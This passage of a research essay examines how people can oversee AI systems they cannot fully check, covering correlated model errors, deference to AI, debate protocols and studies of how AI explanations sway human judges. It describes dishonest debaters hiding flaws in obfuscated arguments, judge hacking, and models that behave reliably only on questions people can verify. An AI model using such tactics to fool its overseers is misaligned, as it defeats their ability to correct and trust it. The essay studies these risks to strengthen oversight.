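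Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs as evidence about interests. In that comparison, 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A model's training reward can bias it in a similar way. If developers rewarded the model for answers that later proved correct, the overseer has some reason to trust its predictions, but if they rewarded it for winning approval, she should expect its errors to be ones that people like. She usually has to rely on the developers to tell her which reward they used, and if all developers reward approval, comparing their models won't reveal the bias.

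Outside evaluators can run tests that the overseer can't, but their results may go out of date. Grundmann gives the human example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that HIV causes AIDS. A developer can replace a model overnight and keep the product's name, so test results are good evidence only about the version tested. Marchal and colleagues propose cryptographically secure credentials that could record a model's version, developer and main training data. An overseer could use them to confirm that she had the version the evaluators tested.

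### What agreement between models adds

Whether a second model's agreement with the first should make the overseer more confident depends on how the second model reached its answer. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who hears the same opinion from 100 followers has no more evidence than if she had heard it only from the guru, even though each follower is as reliable as he is.

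Goldman proves this with Bayes' rule. Suppose X and Y both say that a claim H is true. Their agreement multiplies the odds that H is true by

When two sources, X and Y, both say that a claim H is true, the overseer can calculate how strongly their combined testimony supports H by multiplying two likelihood ratios: [P(X says H | H true) / P(X says H | H false)] × [P(Y says H | X says H, H true) / P(Y says H | X says H, H false)]. The first ratio compares how likely X is to say H if H is true with how likely X is to say it if H is false. The second makes the same comparison for Y, given that X says H.

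The second bracket is the evidence Y adds. If Y blindly follows X, Y always repeats X's claims, so both probabilities in that bracket are 1 and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing by repeating 80% of X's true claims and 80% of X's false ones. Y's agreement is evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

Now suppose two models each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly, and they agree on a question where both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, each bracket is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the odds that they are right are 81 to 1, a probability of about 98.8%. If they always make the same errors, the second bracket is 1, the odds are 9 to 1, and the probability stays at 90%. If the second model is also wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, the probability is about 94%.

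The philosopher John Pollock suggested that a novice may assume experts are independent unless she has evidence that they aren't. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field have often learned from the same third parties. The same is true of language models trained on much of the same text.

### How similar the errors of different models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average on a leaderboard with 71 models, and 42% of the time on another with 349. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time, respectively. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came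 from different companies.

Some of this similarity may be less worrying than it looks. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would choose the same ones more often than chance. And if the answer key is wrong on a question, models that answer it correctly will all seem to have made the same error.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity between models with a statistic that, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave each option. By this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

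Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some correlation is expected because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

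Kim and colleagues found that model judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves. If a judge gets a question wrong, it will mark another model's correct answer as an error. A weaker model overseeing a stronger one may therefore reject right answers, as well as accept wrong ones that it would have given itself.

The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, but more recent work has also found shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison slightly favors the single model, because the researchers needed the answer key to identify the best one. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but an overseer without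 the key couldn't have known which model to believe.

Shared errors occur in forecasting too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Leaving out questions whose answers might have been in the training data barely changed the correlation. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, from a 2014 publication. That comparison may exaggerate the difference, since the people weren't answering the same questions, and a surprising event can make all forecasters wrong in the same direction even if they work independently.

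An overseer can try to make models more independent of each other. Goldman says that a second opinion adds evidence if the second expert used different evidence or critically examined the first expert's reasons. The council could give one model the crash records for Mill Road and another the traffic counts. If both models then conclude that the road is dangerous, a mistake in the crash records can't explain their agreement, but both might still have made the same statistical mistake.

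### Levy's objection

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that people often gain knowledge by using criteria like Goldman's. But he argues that novices can use them only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust people with its degrees, while someone who trusts a rival institution will trust that institution's experts. Both are already checking credentials, so telling the second person to do so won't help him if he trusts the wrong institution.

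To use the criteria without relying on existing trust, Levy argues, a novice would need the very expertise she lacks.

- Performance in argument shows skill and familiarity with the subject, not expertise. Well-prepared debaters will outshine genuine experts who aren't skilled at debate.
- Agreement counts only if the experts are independent enough, and climate sceptics dismiss the scientific consensus as groupthink. Scientists rightly rely on each other's work all the time, and it takes knowledge of the field to tell when they rely on it too much.
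- Meta-experts raise the original problem again, because the novice has to decide which of them to trust. In long-running disputes, both sides can point to people with excellent credentials.
- Interests affect both sides. Levy thinks the pressures on climate scientists distort their work far less than industry money distorts the sceptics', but a novice who is seriously unsure whom to trust can't establish this herself.
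- Track records are often open to dispute. If new brake pads work well, the mechanic has shown that he can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Experts still disagree about whether lockdowns during the COVID pandemic did more good than harm.

Levy compares the novice to an epistemic trespasser, an expert who judges a question outside her field, such as a virologist who decides for herself whether the benefits of a lockdown outweighed its economic costs. Such judgments are usually unreliable. A novice who chooses between experts in a lasting dispute is also judging a question beyond her competence, and she has less training than the trespasser. Once she realizes this, she has a reason to doubt her own verdict. Levy thinks philosophers should stop looking for better criteria and help to create conditions in which trustworthy sources are easier to recognize. For example,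 when buyers could no longer know every seller personally, they came to rely partly on trade associations and government rules instead of personal reputation.

His argument is most convincing for public disputes that have lasted for years. He grants that some records are easy to understand, but says that disputes with such records tend to end because people have already used the evidence. The overseer of a new model may be in a better position, since nobody has tested it on the questions she cares about. She can write the questions herself, keep the answers hidden, and ask each question in different ways. Researchers can also measure how often two models make the same errors, at least on questions with known answers, while a novice can only guess how independent two climate scientists are.

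Levy could reply that the overseer is still trusting her answer key and extending that trust to the model. That is true, but the overseer may have excellent reasons to trust a key that simply records whether it rained.

If she has no such key, Grundmann thinks she should start by trusting an institution. He argues that laypeople can reasonably treat members of the scientific community as experts, because science, when it works properly, selects people by training, open competition and critical scrutiny. Laypeople can then side with the majority of those experts, and withdraw their trust if they learn that the selection has gone wrong. Marchal and colleagues argue that society has to build institutions for AI systems comparable to the peer review and penalties for dishonesty that support the credibility of human experts.

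### How far to defer to a more reliable model

Philosophers disagree about what an overseer should do with her own opinion when she has good evidence that a model is more reliable than she is. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) discusses two views first developed for human authorities. Preemptionists such as Linda Zagzebski hold that the authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons, because mixing in less reliable reasons will make her right less often. On the total evidence view, which Lange prefers, she should weigh the verdict together with her own reasons.

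Suppose the model is right on 90% of yes/no questions, the overseer is right on 60%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the model is right about 86% of the time, so she should still adopt its answer. When they agree, it is right about 93% of the time. She therefore adopts the same answer on both views in every case. But on the total evidence view, she can also take into account that the risk of error is about 14% when they disagree, compared with about 7% when they agree, and decide to check further.

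Lange thinks the usual objections to preemptionism are stronger for AI than for human experts. An AI system shows no hesitation, so users may assume it has considered everything they know. A doctor who stops using her own medical reasoning may also lose the skill to catch the system's mistakes.

Lange would have users defer to a proven AI system by default, but hold back in four situations:

- the question is outside the field in which the system has proved reliable;
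- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees;
- the user knows something relevant that the system probably didn't consider, for example that a patient moved during a scan.

Lange thinks few current systems meet the standard for deference, though some narrow medical-imaging tools come close. The safeguard about disagreement is also weaker than it seems if the other authority is another model, because disagreement won't reveal an error that both models make.

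In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue that a good average record is never enough to justify relying on a particular answer. Among other things, they require a system to show users when a question is beyond its competence, and to let them inspect and contest the basis for its answers. But inspecting that basis means judging the argument again, so an overseer who turned to the source because she couldn't judge the argument can apply only part of this standard.

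### Whether a record carries over to questions nobody can check

Lange's rule about proven fields is hard to apply because fields have no sharp boundaries. Karnatak and colleagues note that a model may do impressively well on one task and fail unexpectedly on a similar one. The risk is greatest when the model's record comes from questions whose answers people eventually learn, but they will never learn the answer to the new question. The council will find out how many crashes happen on Mill Road next year, but if it lowers the speed limit, it will never observe how many would have happened at the old one.

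Suppose a model has predicted crash numbers accurately for years and now claims that the new speed limit prevented four crashes. A traffic engineer with the same record would deserve some trust on this claim too, since she probably uses the same knowledge for both. An overseer has less reason to assume this of a model. Its developers can reward accurate predictions once the results are in, but for claims about what would otherwise have happened, they may only be able to reward answers that graders approve of. The model could then learn to predict accurately but to make whatever claims about prevented crashes graders find convincing.

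More successful predictions wouldn't show whether a model is as reliable on questions the overseer can't check as on those she can. A consistent model might be right 90% of the time on both kinds, while an uneven one might be right 90% of the time on checkable questions but only 50% on the rest. Both are equally likely to produce any given record on checkable questions, so the overseer can't use that record to work out which one she has. She may have other reasons to think consistent models are more common, for example that both kinds of question draw on much of the same knowledge.

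A model can behave in this uneven way only if it can tell the two kinds of question apart, which will often be easy. For example, people will clearly be able to check an answer about the number of crashes next March but not one about crashes that never happened.

If questions are expensive but possible to check, the overseer can collect the model's answers to a large set of them, then pick 100 at random and pay experts to check those. If the experts find ten errors, the error rate for the whole set is probably between 5% and 18%. As with the conference schedule, the model answers before the random choice, so it can't put more effort into those 100. But no expert can look up how many crashes the new limit prevented, so to judge that claim the overseer has to go back to the model's reasons, perhaps with a rival model to criticize them.

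## The view that a contest between AIs makes up for the judge's weakness

A rival model can tell an overseer what the first model left out. When a model told the councillor about only the three towns where crashes fell, a second model with access to the same records could have mentioned the other nine. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using such contests to supervise models more capable than their judges.

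In this proposal, two models each answer a question, and their answers may be the same. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks a winner. One model's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting the other's false statements pass. The judge has to assess only the point on which the two models finally disagree, not the whole case for an answer.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes the proposer's claim about how a library behaves when the function calls it. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can now look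 up the version number without understanding the rest of the change.

The exchange is evidence about the whole change only if the critic chose its best objection. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a novice watching two professionals play Go. She can't evaluate their moves, but she can count the score at the end, and the result is evidence about the moves because each player was looking for the best reply. The players must be about equally strong, so Irving and colleagues suggest using two copies of one model. But copies share blind spots. If both wrongly believe that the live system runs the documented version, the critic won't object and the judge won't learn of the error.

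The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. Debate also helps only if someone can eventually show the judge the decisive evidence. For example, two models can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever uncovers it.

### Ten rounds to find one false step

Suppose a model adds up 1,024 invoices in order and makes one mistake, so the total it reports is too high. The judge has time to check only one addition. A critic has also added up the invoices and says the total is wrong.

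The proposer must first state its running total after 512 invoices. If that figure is wrong, the first half contains a mistake, and if it is right, the second half does. The critic names the half, the proposer states its running total at the middle of that half, and they continue in the same way. Each round halves the disputed part, so ten rounds reduce it from 1,024 additions to one. The judge then sees a running total that both models accept, one invoice, and the proposer's next running total. She can tell who is right by adding the invoice to the first total and comparing the result with the second.

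A dishonest proposer can't avoid being caught by changing its halfway figure, because at least one half will still contain a false claim. An honest proposer is also safe, since a critic that disputes a correct total will end up disputing a correct addition. Doubling the number of invoices adds only one round, so twenty rounds are enough for more than a million. The critic has to know which half to choose each time, and here it does because it can add up the invoices itself.

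### What the complexity result claims

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe which questions this method could answer. They replace the human judge with a program that never makes a mistake and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one model supplies an answer with evidence to check, the judge can handle NP, which covers questions with short, checkable proofs. If two models debate for a polynomial number of rounds, the judge can handle PSPACE, the class of all questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

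PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger, though nobody has proved this. One problem in PSPACE is counting the primes below an enormous number. The proposer states the count for the whole range and for each half, and the critic picks a half whose count is wrong. They repeat this on the chosen half until they disagree about a single number, and the judge then tests whether that number is prime.

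A single model can also prove any claim in PSPACE to a judge who questions it at random, as in the interactive proofs described earlier. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) adds a rival model because this result fails when the computation has to consult a black box, such as a person's opinion, that nobody can write down as a program. A contest between two models can still work in that case.

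The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible move. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The result shows that the judge's limited computing power doesn't by itself prevent her from supervising far more capable models, but real models may not be able to find the winning moves.

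### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people played all the roles. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose the 1,024 steps are technical claims that would each take a specialist a day to check. The conclusion depends on all of them, and one is false. A separate calculation shows the critic that the conclusion is wrong, but not which step is false. The critic must therefore guess which half to choose in each round, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false step after ten rounds. Otherwise the judge examines a true step, finds nothing wrong with it, and sides with the dishonest proposer.

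Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number built to be extremely hard to factor. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one is false could also factor the number.

They also describe a general recipe for such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about equally likely to be true or false if its answer is wrong. It asserts the claim, argues that the answer follows, and then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, it is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

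The judge can't reject every long argument in which the critic suspects an error but can't locate it, because a dishonest critic could say the same about an honest argument. Checking steps at random helps as little here as it did with the conference schedule. In an argument of 1,024 steps, the judge would have to check 973 to have a 95% chance of finding a single flaw.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think the RSA argument would cause trouble in a real debate, because the judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried by dishonest arguments about physics problems, such as how a ball on a string moves, that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones. These were a few hand-built examples, and nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. But the problem is plausible because, as in Nguyen's example of the pediatrician,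 an expert can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer from long experience without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. She may then know that a rival's argument is wrong but be unable to say where.

They concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to check thoroughly or robust enough to hold despite a few errors. Later protocols exploit these two possibilities.

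### Writing out every step

In doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 protocol, the proposer writes out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge directly. The critic checks them all and points to one supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, the number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is.

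This prevents obfuscation because the proposer must explain every difficult claim. To argue that RSA-2048 is prime by ruling out factors, it would have to write a separate division for each of more than 10³⁰⁰ possible factors, which is too many to finish, so it can't win with that argument.

Honest models can run into the same limit. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation can be short for an AI but far too long to write out in steps that people can judge. For the program in the earlier example, the proposer would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. The protocol also assumes that both models can accurately predict how people would judge each step.

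### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

The prover-estimator protocol of 2025 no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. One model, the prover, divides its claim into a few smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and says which. The two models repeat the process on that claim, and a human judges the final claim. The prover earns points in proportion to the errors it exposes in the estimates, if it gets their direction right.

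Suppose the prover divides its false conclusion into four claims, each of those into four more, and so on for five levels. Again, one of the 1,024 claims at the bottom is false, but neither model knows which. The estimator can give each of the first four claims a 1/4 chance of being false, each claim at the next level a 1/16 chance, and so on down to 1/1,024 at the bottom. If the prover leads the judge to a true claim, the estimator was off by only 1/1,024, so the prover earns almost nothing even though the estimator couldn't find the error.

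Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this against any dishonest prover, on average over many questions, with computing power comparable to the prover's. For an honest prover to win, two conditions must hold. It has to know the answers to all the smaller claims it uses, and its argument has to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable at a given level if the following holds for every error rate *ε*:

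if each smaller claim has at most probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*.

A low *ρ* means that the argument tolerates errors well. If a conclusion depends directly on all 1,024 claims, *ρ* is 1,024. An error rate of 1/1,024 per claim could then make the conclusion wrong every time, because there might always be exactly one error.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even if they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. Long proofs in which every step is essential therefore do badly, although they are ideal for a computer to check in Lean. A conclusion that rests on many separate studies does better, because it can still hold if some of them contain mistakes. The theorem's original version used a faulty definition of stability, which three of the coauthors found and fixed in the version dated July 2026.

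The same three coauthors also worked on *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which uses a simpler protocol with the same notion of stability. The critic can either dispute one of the proposer's smaller claims or show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the proposer loses. Suppose a proposer says that most of the 99 papers on a question support its view, and names 66 of them. If fewer than half do, at least 17 of the 66 are wrongly listed. A paper picked at random from the 66 has about a one in four chance of being one of these, so 11 picks would find one with more than 95% probability. But if the proposer names only 50 papers, a single wrong one could overturn the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50. A proposer who relies on such a narrow majority loses under this protocol.

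Debate saves the judge more work when the papers' claims need arguments of their own. If the argument has three levels, with 99 claims supporting each claim above them, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. If *ρ* is 4 at every level, one run of the debate exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/4³, or 1/64. About 190 runs, each ending in one human judgment, would be enough to expose it with 95% probability. Unlike the 2025 theorem, this guarantee holds for every question rather than only on average, and the honest strategy works whatever the opponent does.

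Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same argument if it treats human judgment as a black box, which confirms the difficulty with obfuscated arguments. Five levels of four essential claims give a *ρ* of 4 at each level, and 4⁵ is 1,024, so the debaters have no general shortcut that saves them from examining a large share of the 1,024 claims. Li and colleagues think judges should be suspicious anyway of arguments that rely on imprecise human judgments and fail if one of them is wrong. That policy is sensible for an overseer who wants to avoid accepting false conclusions, but some true conclusions rest on a narrow majority of the evidence, and she won't be able to accept those.

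### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define a question's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge must read, from the debate and the original input combined, to decide the question correctly.

Imagine a computation made of simple logic gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names a gate whose output is wrong. With 1,024 gates, the judge needs 10 bits to read which gate the critic means. She reads 3 more, the gate's two inputs and its claimed output, and checks whether they fit. In general, for a computation with *s* gates, she needs at most

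log₂(*s*) + 3

bits. A computation with a trillion gates would require no more than 43.

If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits under any method, which is about 20 for an input of a million bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read barely helps. The paper also shows that for any question debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log(*n*).

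These figures measure how much the judge reads, not how hard the material is to understand. A judge can easily check a logic gate but may need an hour to check one step in a legal argument. The results also assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and would therefore find the flaw in any obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters have limited computing power or the judge has to consult human values. For now, the theory shows that reading time need not be the obstacle if the critic can find the error and the judge can recognize it.

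### Whose answers count as correct

In the theory of doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate, a person's answer to a small question is correct by definition. The 2023 paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The review excludes studies with clear methodological flaws. When the proposer excludes a study, it must state how likely a person is to say that the study is flawed, for example 3/4. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study. The proposer wins if about three quarters of them say it is flawed, whether or not they are right.

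Under the debate theorems, the verdict will match the one the same people would reach if they had time to judge every step. This helps an overseer who has ten minutes and couldn't find the flaw herself, but the verdict is still only as accurate as her own answers. Suppose two models debate whether a function is correct to give 29 days for February 2100, and the reviewer believes that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year. They narrow the dispute to whether 2100 is a leap year, she says that it is, and the model defending the faulty function wins, which is the correct result by the theorems' standard. Zhang and colleagues contrast this approach with their own, in which the truth is fixed independently of the person's answers and the person may carry out a check incorrectly.

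A supporter of debate can reply that the honest model should continue the debate until it reaches a question the reviewer can answer reliably. For example, it could point her to the newspaper archive and ask what date followed February 28 in 1900. If the final questions are all of this kind, or as simple as adding two numbers, her answers will agree with the facts, and a guarantee relative to those answers will also give her absolute grounds. On questions about what she wants, her own answer is already the right standard.

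Many disputes may never reach such a simple question. Irving and colleagues worry that an honest model's argument could rely on a premise that both models accept but the judge doesn't, and that people tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. They also imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. The critic has to name the first mistake, so it can't dispute the earlier steps. The judge might then have to decide whether a sentence about "free functors" follows from three others about "left adjoints", without knowing what the words mean. Sometimes the judge can decide from the form of the sentences alone. But a model might slip in a step that merely looks logical, and Irving and colleagues say experiments are needed to find out whether people would notice.

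### Systematic errors and juries

In the 2023 protocol, many raters can answer the same small question, so their random errors average out. But its theorems don't cover a judge who consistently gets certain questions wrong, a case Brown-Cohen and colleagues left as an open problem.

According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), later work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and argued on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. Irving had also suggested in 2025 that using several judges would help.

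Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, and the judge would wrongly approve a mistake in any of ten particular steps, about 1% of the total. If the proposer's mistake fell at random, she would miss it about 1% of the time. But a proposer that knew her weaknesses could put its mistake in one of those ten steps. The critic would find the mistake and lead her to it, but she would approve it every time, so a better critic wouldn't prevent this problem, which is called judge hacking.

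Suppose five judges vote, and each would miss a mistake in 10% of the steps. If their weak spots are independent, a majority would miss only about 0.9%, or nine of the 1,024 steps, but if they all have the same weak spots, the figure stays at 10% however many judges vote. Judges with different weak spots therefore leave a dishonest proposer fewer steps in which to hide an error, though it could still use the remaining nine if it knew who the judges were. Choosing the judges at random after the proposer has written its argument would make this harder.

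Choosing judges at random doesn't correct a mistake that most people make. If 60% of people believe that 2100 is a leap year, the majority of a random jury of five will be wrong about 68% of the time, and the majority of a jury of 101 about 98% of the time. Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that better judges could get more weight, and that developers could avoid questions that people judge badly. Both remedies require knowing where people go wrong. When the answer to a question isn't known, whoever assigns the weights has to work out which judges to trust, just as Goldman's novice has to choose between experts.

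## How well people and weaker models judge a single justification

A jury or a rival model is worth adding only if a judge working alone often makes mistakes. In the simplest experiments, one model gives an answer and its reasons, and nobody argues against it. The judge's accuracy is a poor measure of her skill here. If the model is right 78% of the time, a judge who accepts everything will also be right 78% of the time. It is more informative to compare how often she accepts the model's right answers with how often she accepts its wrong ones.

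### Checking facts with an AI's explanation

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with 80 online workers. Each worker judged 20 claims, half true, that people had written to fool fact-checkers. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and wrote a paragraph explaining whether it was true. Its verdict was correct for 78% of the claims. The researchers divided the workers into five groups of 16 and showed each group different material. The table gives the share of claims that the workers judged correctly.

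| What the workers saw | ChatGPT's explanation was right | ChatGPT's explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| The explanation and the passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |

Workers who saw only the explanation accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. Overall, they were right 74% of the time, compared with 59% for workers without help, but they would have reached 78% by always agreeing with ChatGPT. Workers who read the passages instead were about as accurate overall (73%) but took two and a half minutes per claim rather than one. They were much less likely to share ChatGPT's mistakes.

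Workers who saw both the explanation and the passages were right only 43% of the time when the explanation was wrong, not significantly better than the 35% for workers who saw the explanation alone. The passages should have let them catch the mistakes, and they probably read the passages, since they spent as long as workers who had nothing else. Some may have read them with ChatGPT's verdict already in mind, but groups of 16 are too small to be sure.

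Workers who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT denied the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then stated that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader can catch this contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes. When workers rejected an explanation that was right, they usually relied on memory or a guess. One of them accepted a false claim about a music room at Alcatraz because he thought he remembered the room from a tour.

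Asking ChatGPT to argue for both verdicts made workers defer to it less overall. They did better where its original explanation had been wrong and worse where it had been right.

### Questioning the model and searching the web

Unlike the workers in that study, who couldn't ask ChatGPT anything, the 192 participants in Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025) could question a language model freely. Each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave their own answer with a probability before questioning the model, then answered again afterwards. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got exactly three of the four right.

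Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, still below the model's own 75%. People moved toward the model's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they could partly tell the difference. But in the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, people reached the right answer only 72 times. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model itself gave the right answer. In another 40, people noticed a contradiction in its replies or pieced the answer together from them, so questioning corrected about one in five of the model's errors.

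The questions took about seven minutes each, and nobody could look anything up. Recchia and colleagues removed both limits in a second study, paying 106 freelancers to answer 48 such questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of web research on each. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written, which they could research to test its answer. For a translation of "I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, the list began with the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the options.

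The list made no difference overall. People were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would have helped a non-expert, so a better list might have helped. Another ten people researched the questions without AI and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI lowered anyone's accuracy, but any average gain from it was probably small.

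After researching a question, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Someone who checks three details of a wrong answer and finds two correct may be reassured. Another possible explanation is that web pages would have misled anyone on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to compare these people with a large group who researched the same questions without seeing an answer first.

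These results are worse than those of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants did better with a model than the participants or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the earlier data and found that, on factual exam questions, participants were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. They suggest that people answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. The pattern could also arise if people talked longer about harder questions. But if Recchia and colleagues are right, the advantage of working with the model came from facts that the participants knew and the model lacked, and it will shrink as models become more knowledgeable.

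### Features that make an explanation convincing

Irrelevant material can make a bad explanation more appealing. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate short explanations of psychological findings. Some were good, while others merely restated the finding. The researchers added a logically irrelevant remark about the brain to half of the explanations. Novices could tell good explanations from bad ones without the remark, but with it they found the bad ones considerably more satisfying. The remark had the same effect on students taking a neuroscience course, but not on experts.

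Length has a similar effect on readers of AI explanations. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024) asked 301 people to judge from a model's explanation how likely its answer to an exam or trivia question was to be right. The researchers calculated how often a person had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. With the models' ordinary explanations, people reached 59% to 60%. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers, which participants never saw, reached 75% to 78%.

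In a second experiment, people read long explanations for some questions, short ones for others, and for the rest only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations (54%) than with the bare statements (57%).

Both figures are low partly because the researchers used phrases such as "I am not sure" regardless of how sure the model was. When the researchers looked only at cases where the phrase happened to match the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But people still didn't answer more questions correctly themselves, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell them the right one. The benefit also depends on the phrase being honest. If developers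 reward approval, they may teach a model to sound sure whenever that gets its answers accepted.

Many models now display a version of their step-by-step reasoning. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this makes a model seem to think, and so seem reasonable to defer to. They say that whether a person defers also depends on whether she believes the model knows more than she does. They ran no experiment, so their claim about displayed reasoning remains a hypothesis, but they cite related findings from medicine. In one study, some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, AI explanations made laypeople more likely to follow the AI, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its wrong advice.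 Weisberg's novices and experts differed in the same way.

Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be discouraged from asking models for their reasons. This would remove some misplaced confidence, but it would also remove the contradictions that led people in the studies by Si and Recchia to most of the errors they caught. A developer could keep the reasons but stop presenting them as a record of the model's thinking.

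*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was better than human experts at persuading people in written conversations. This doesn't show how often AI misled people, since the measure counts someone convinced by a sound argument the same as someone misled. But it gives an overseer a reason to distrust her own feeling of conviction, which she learned to rely on while listening to less persuasive speakers.

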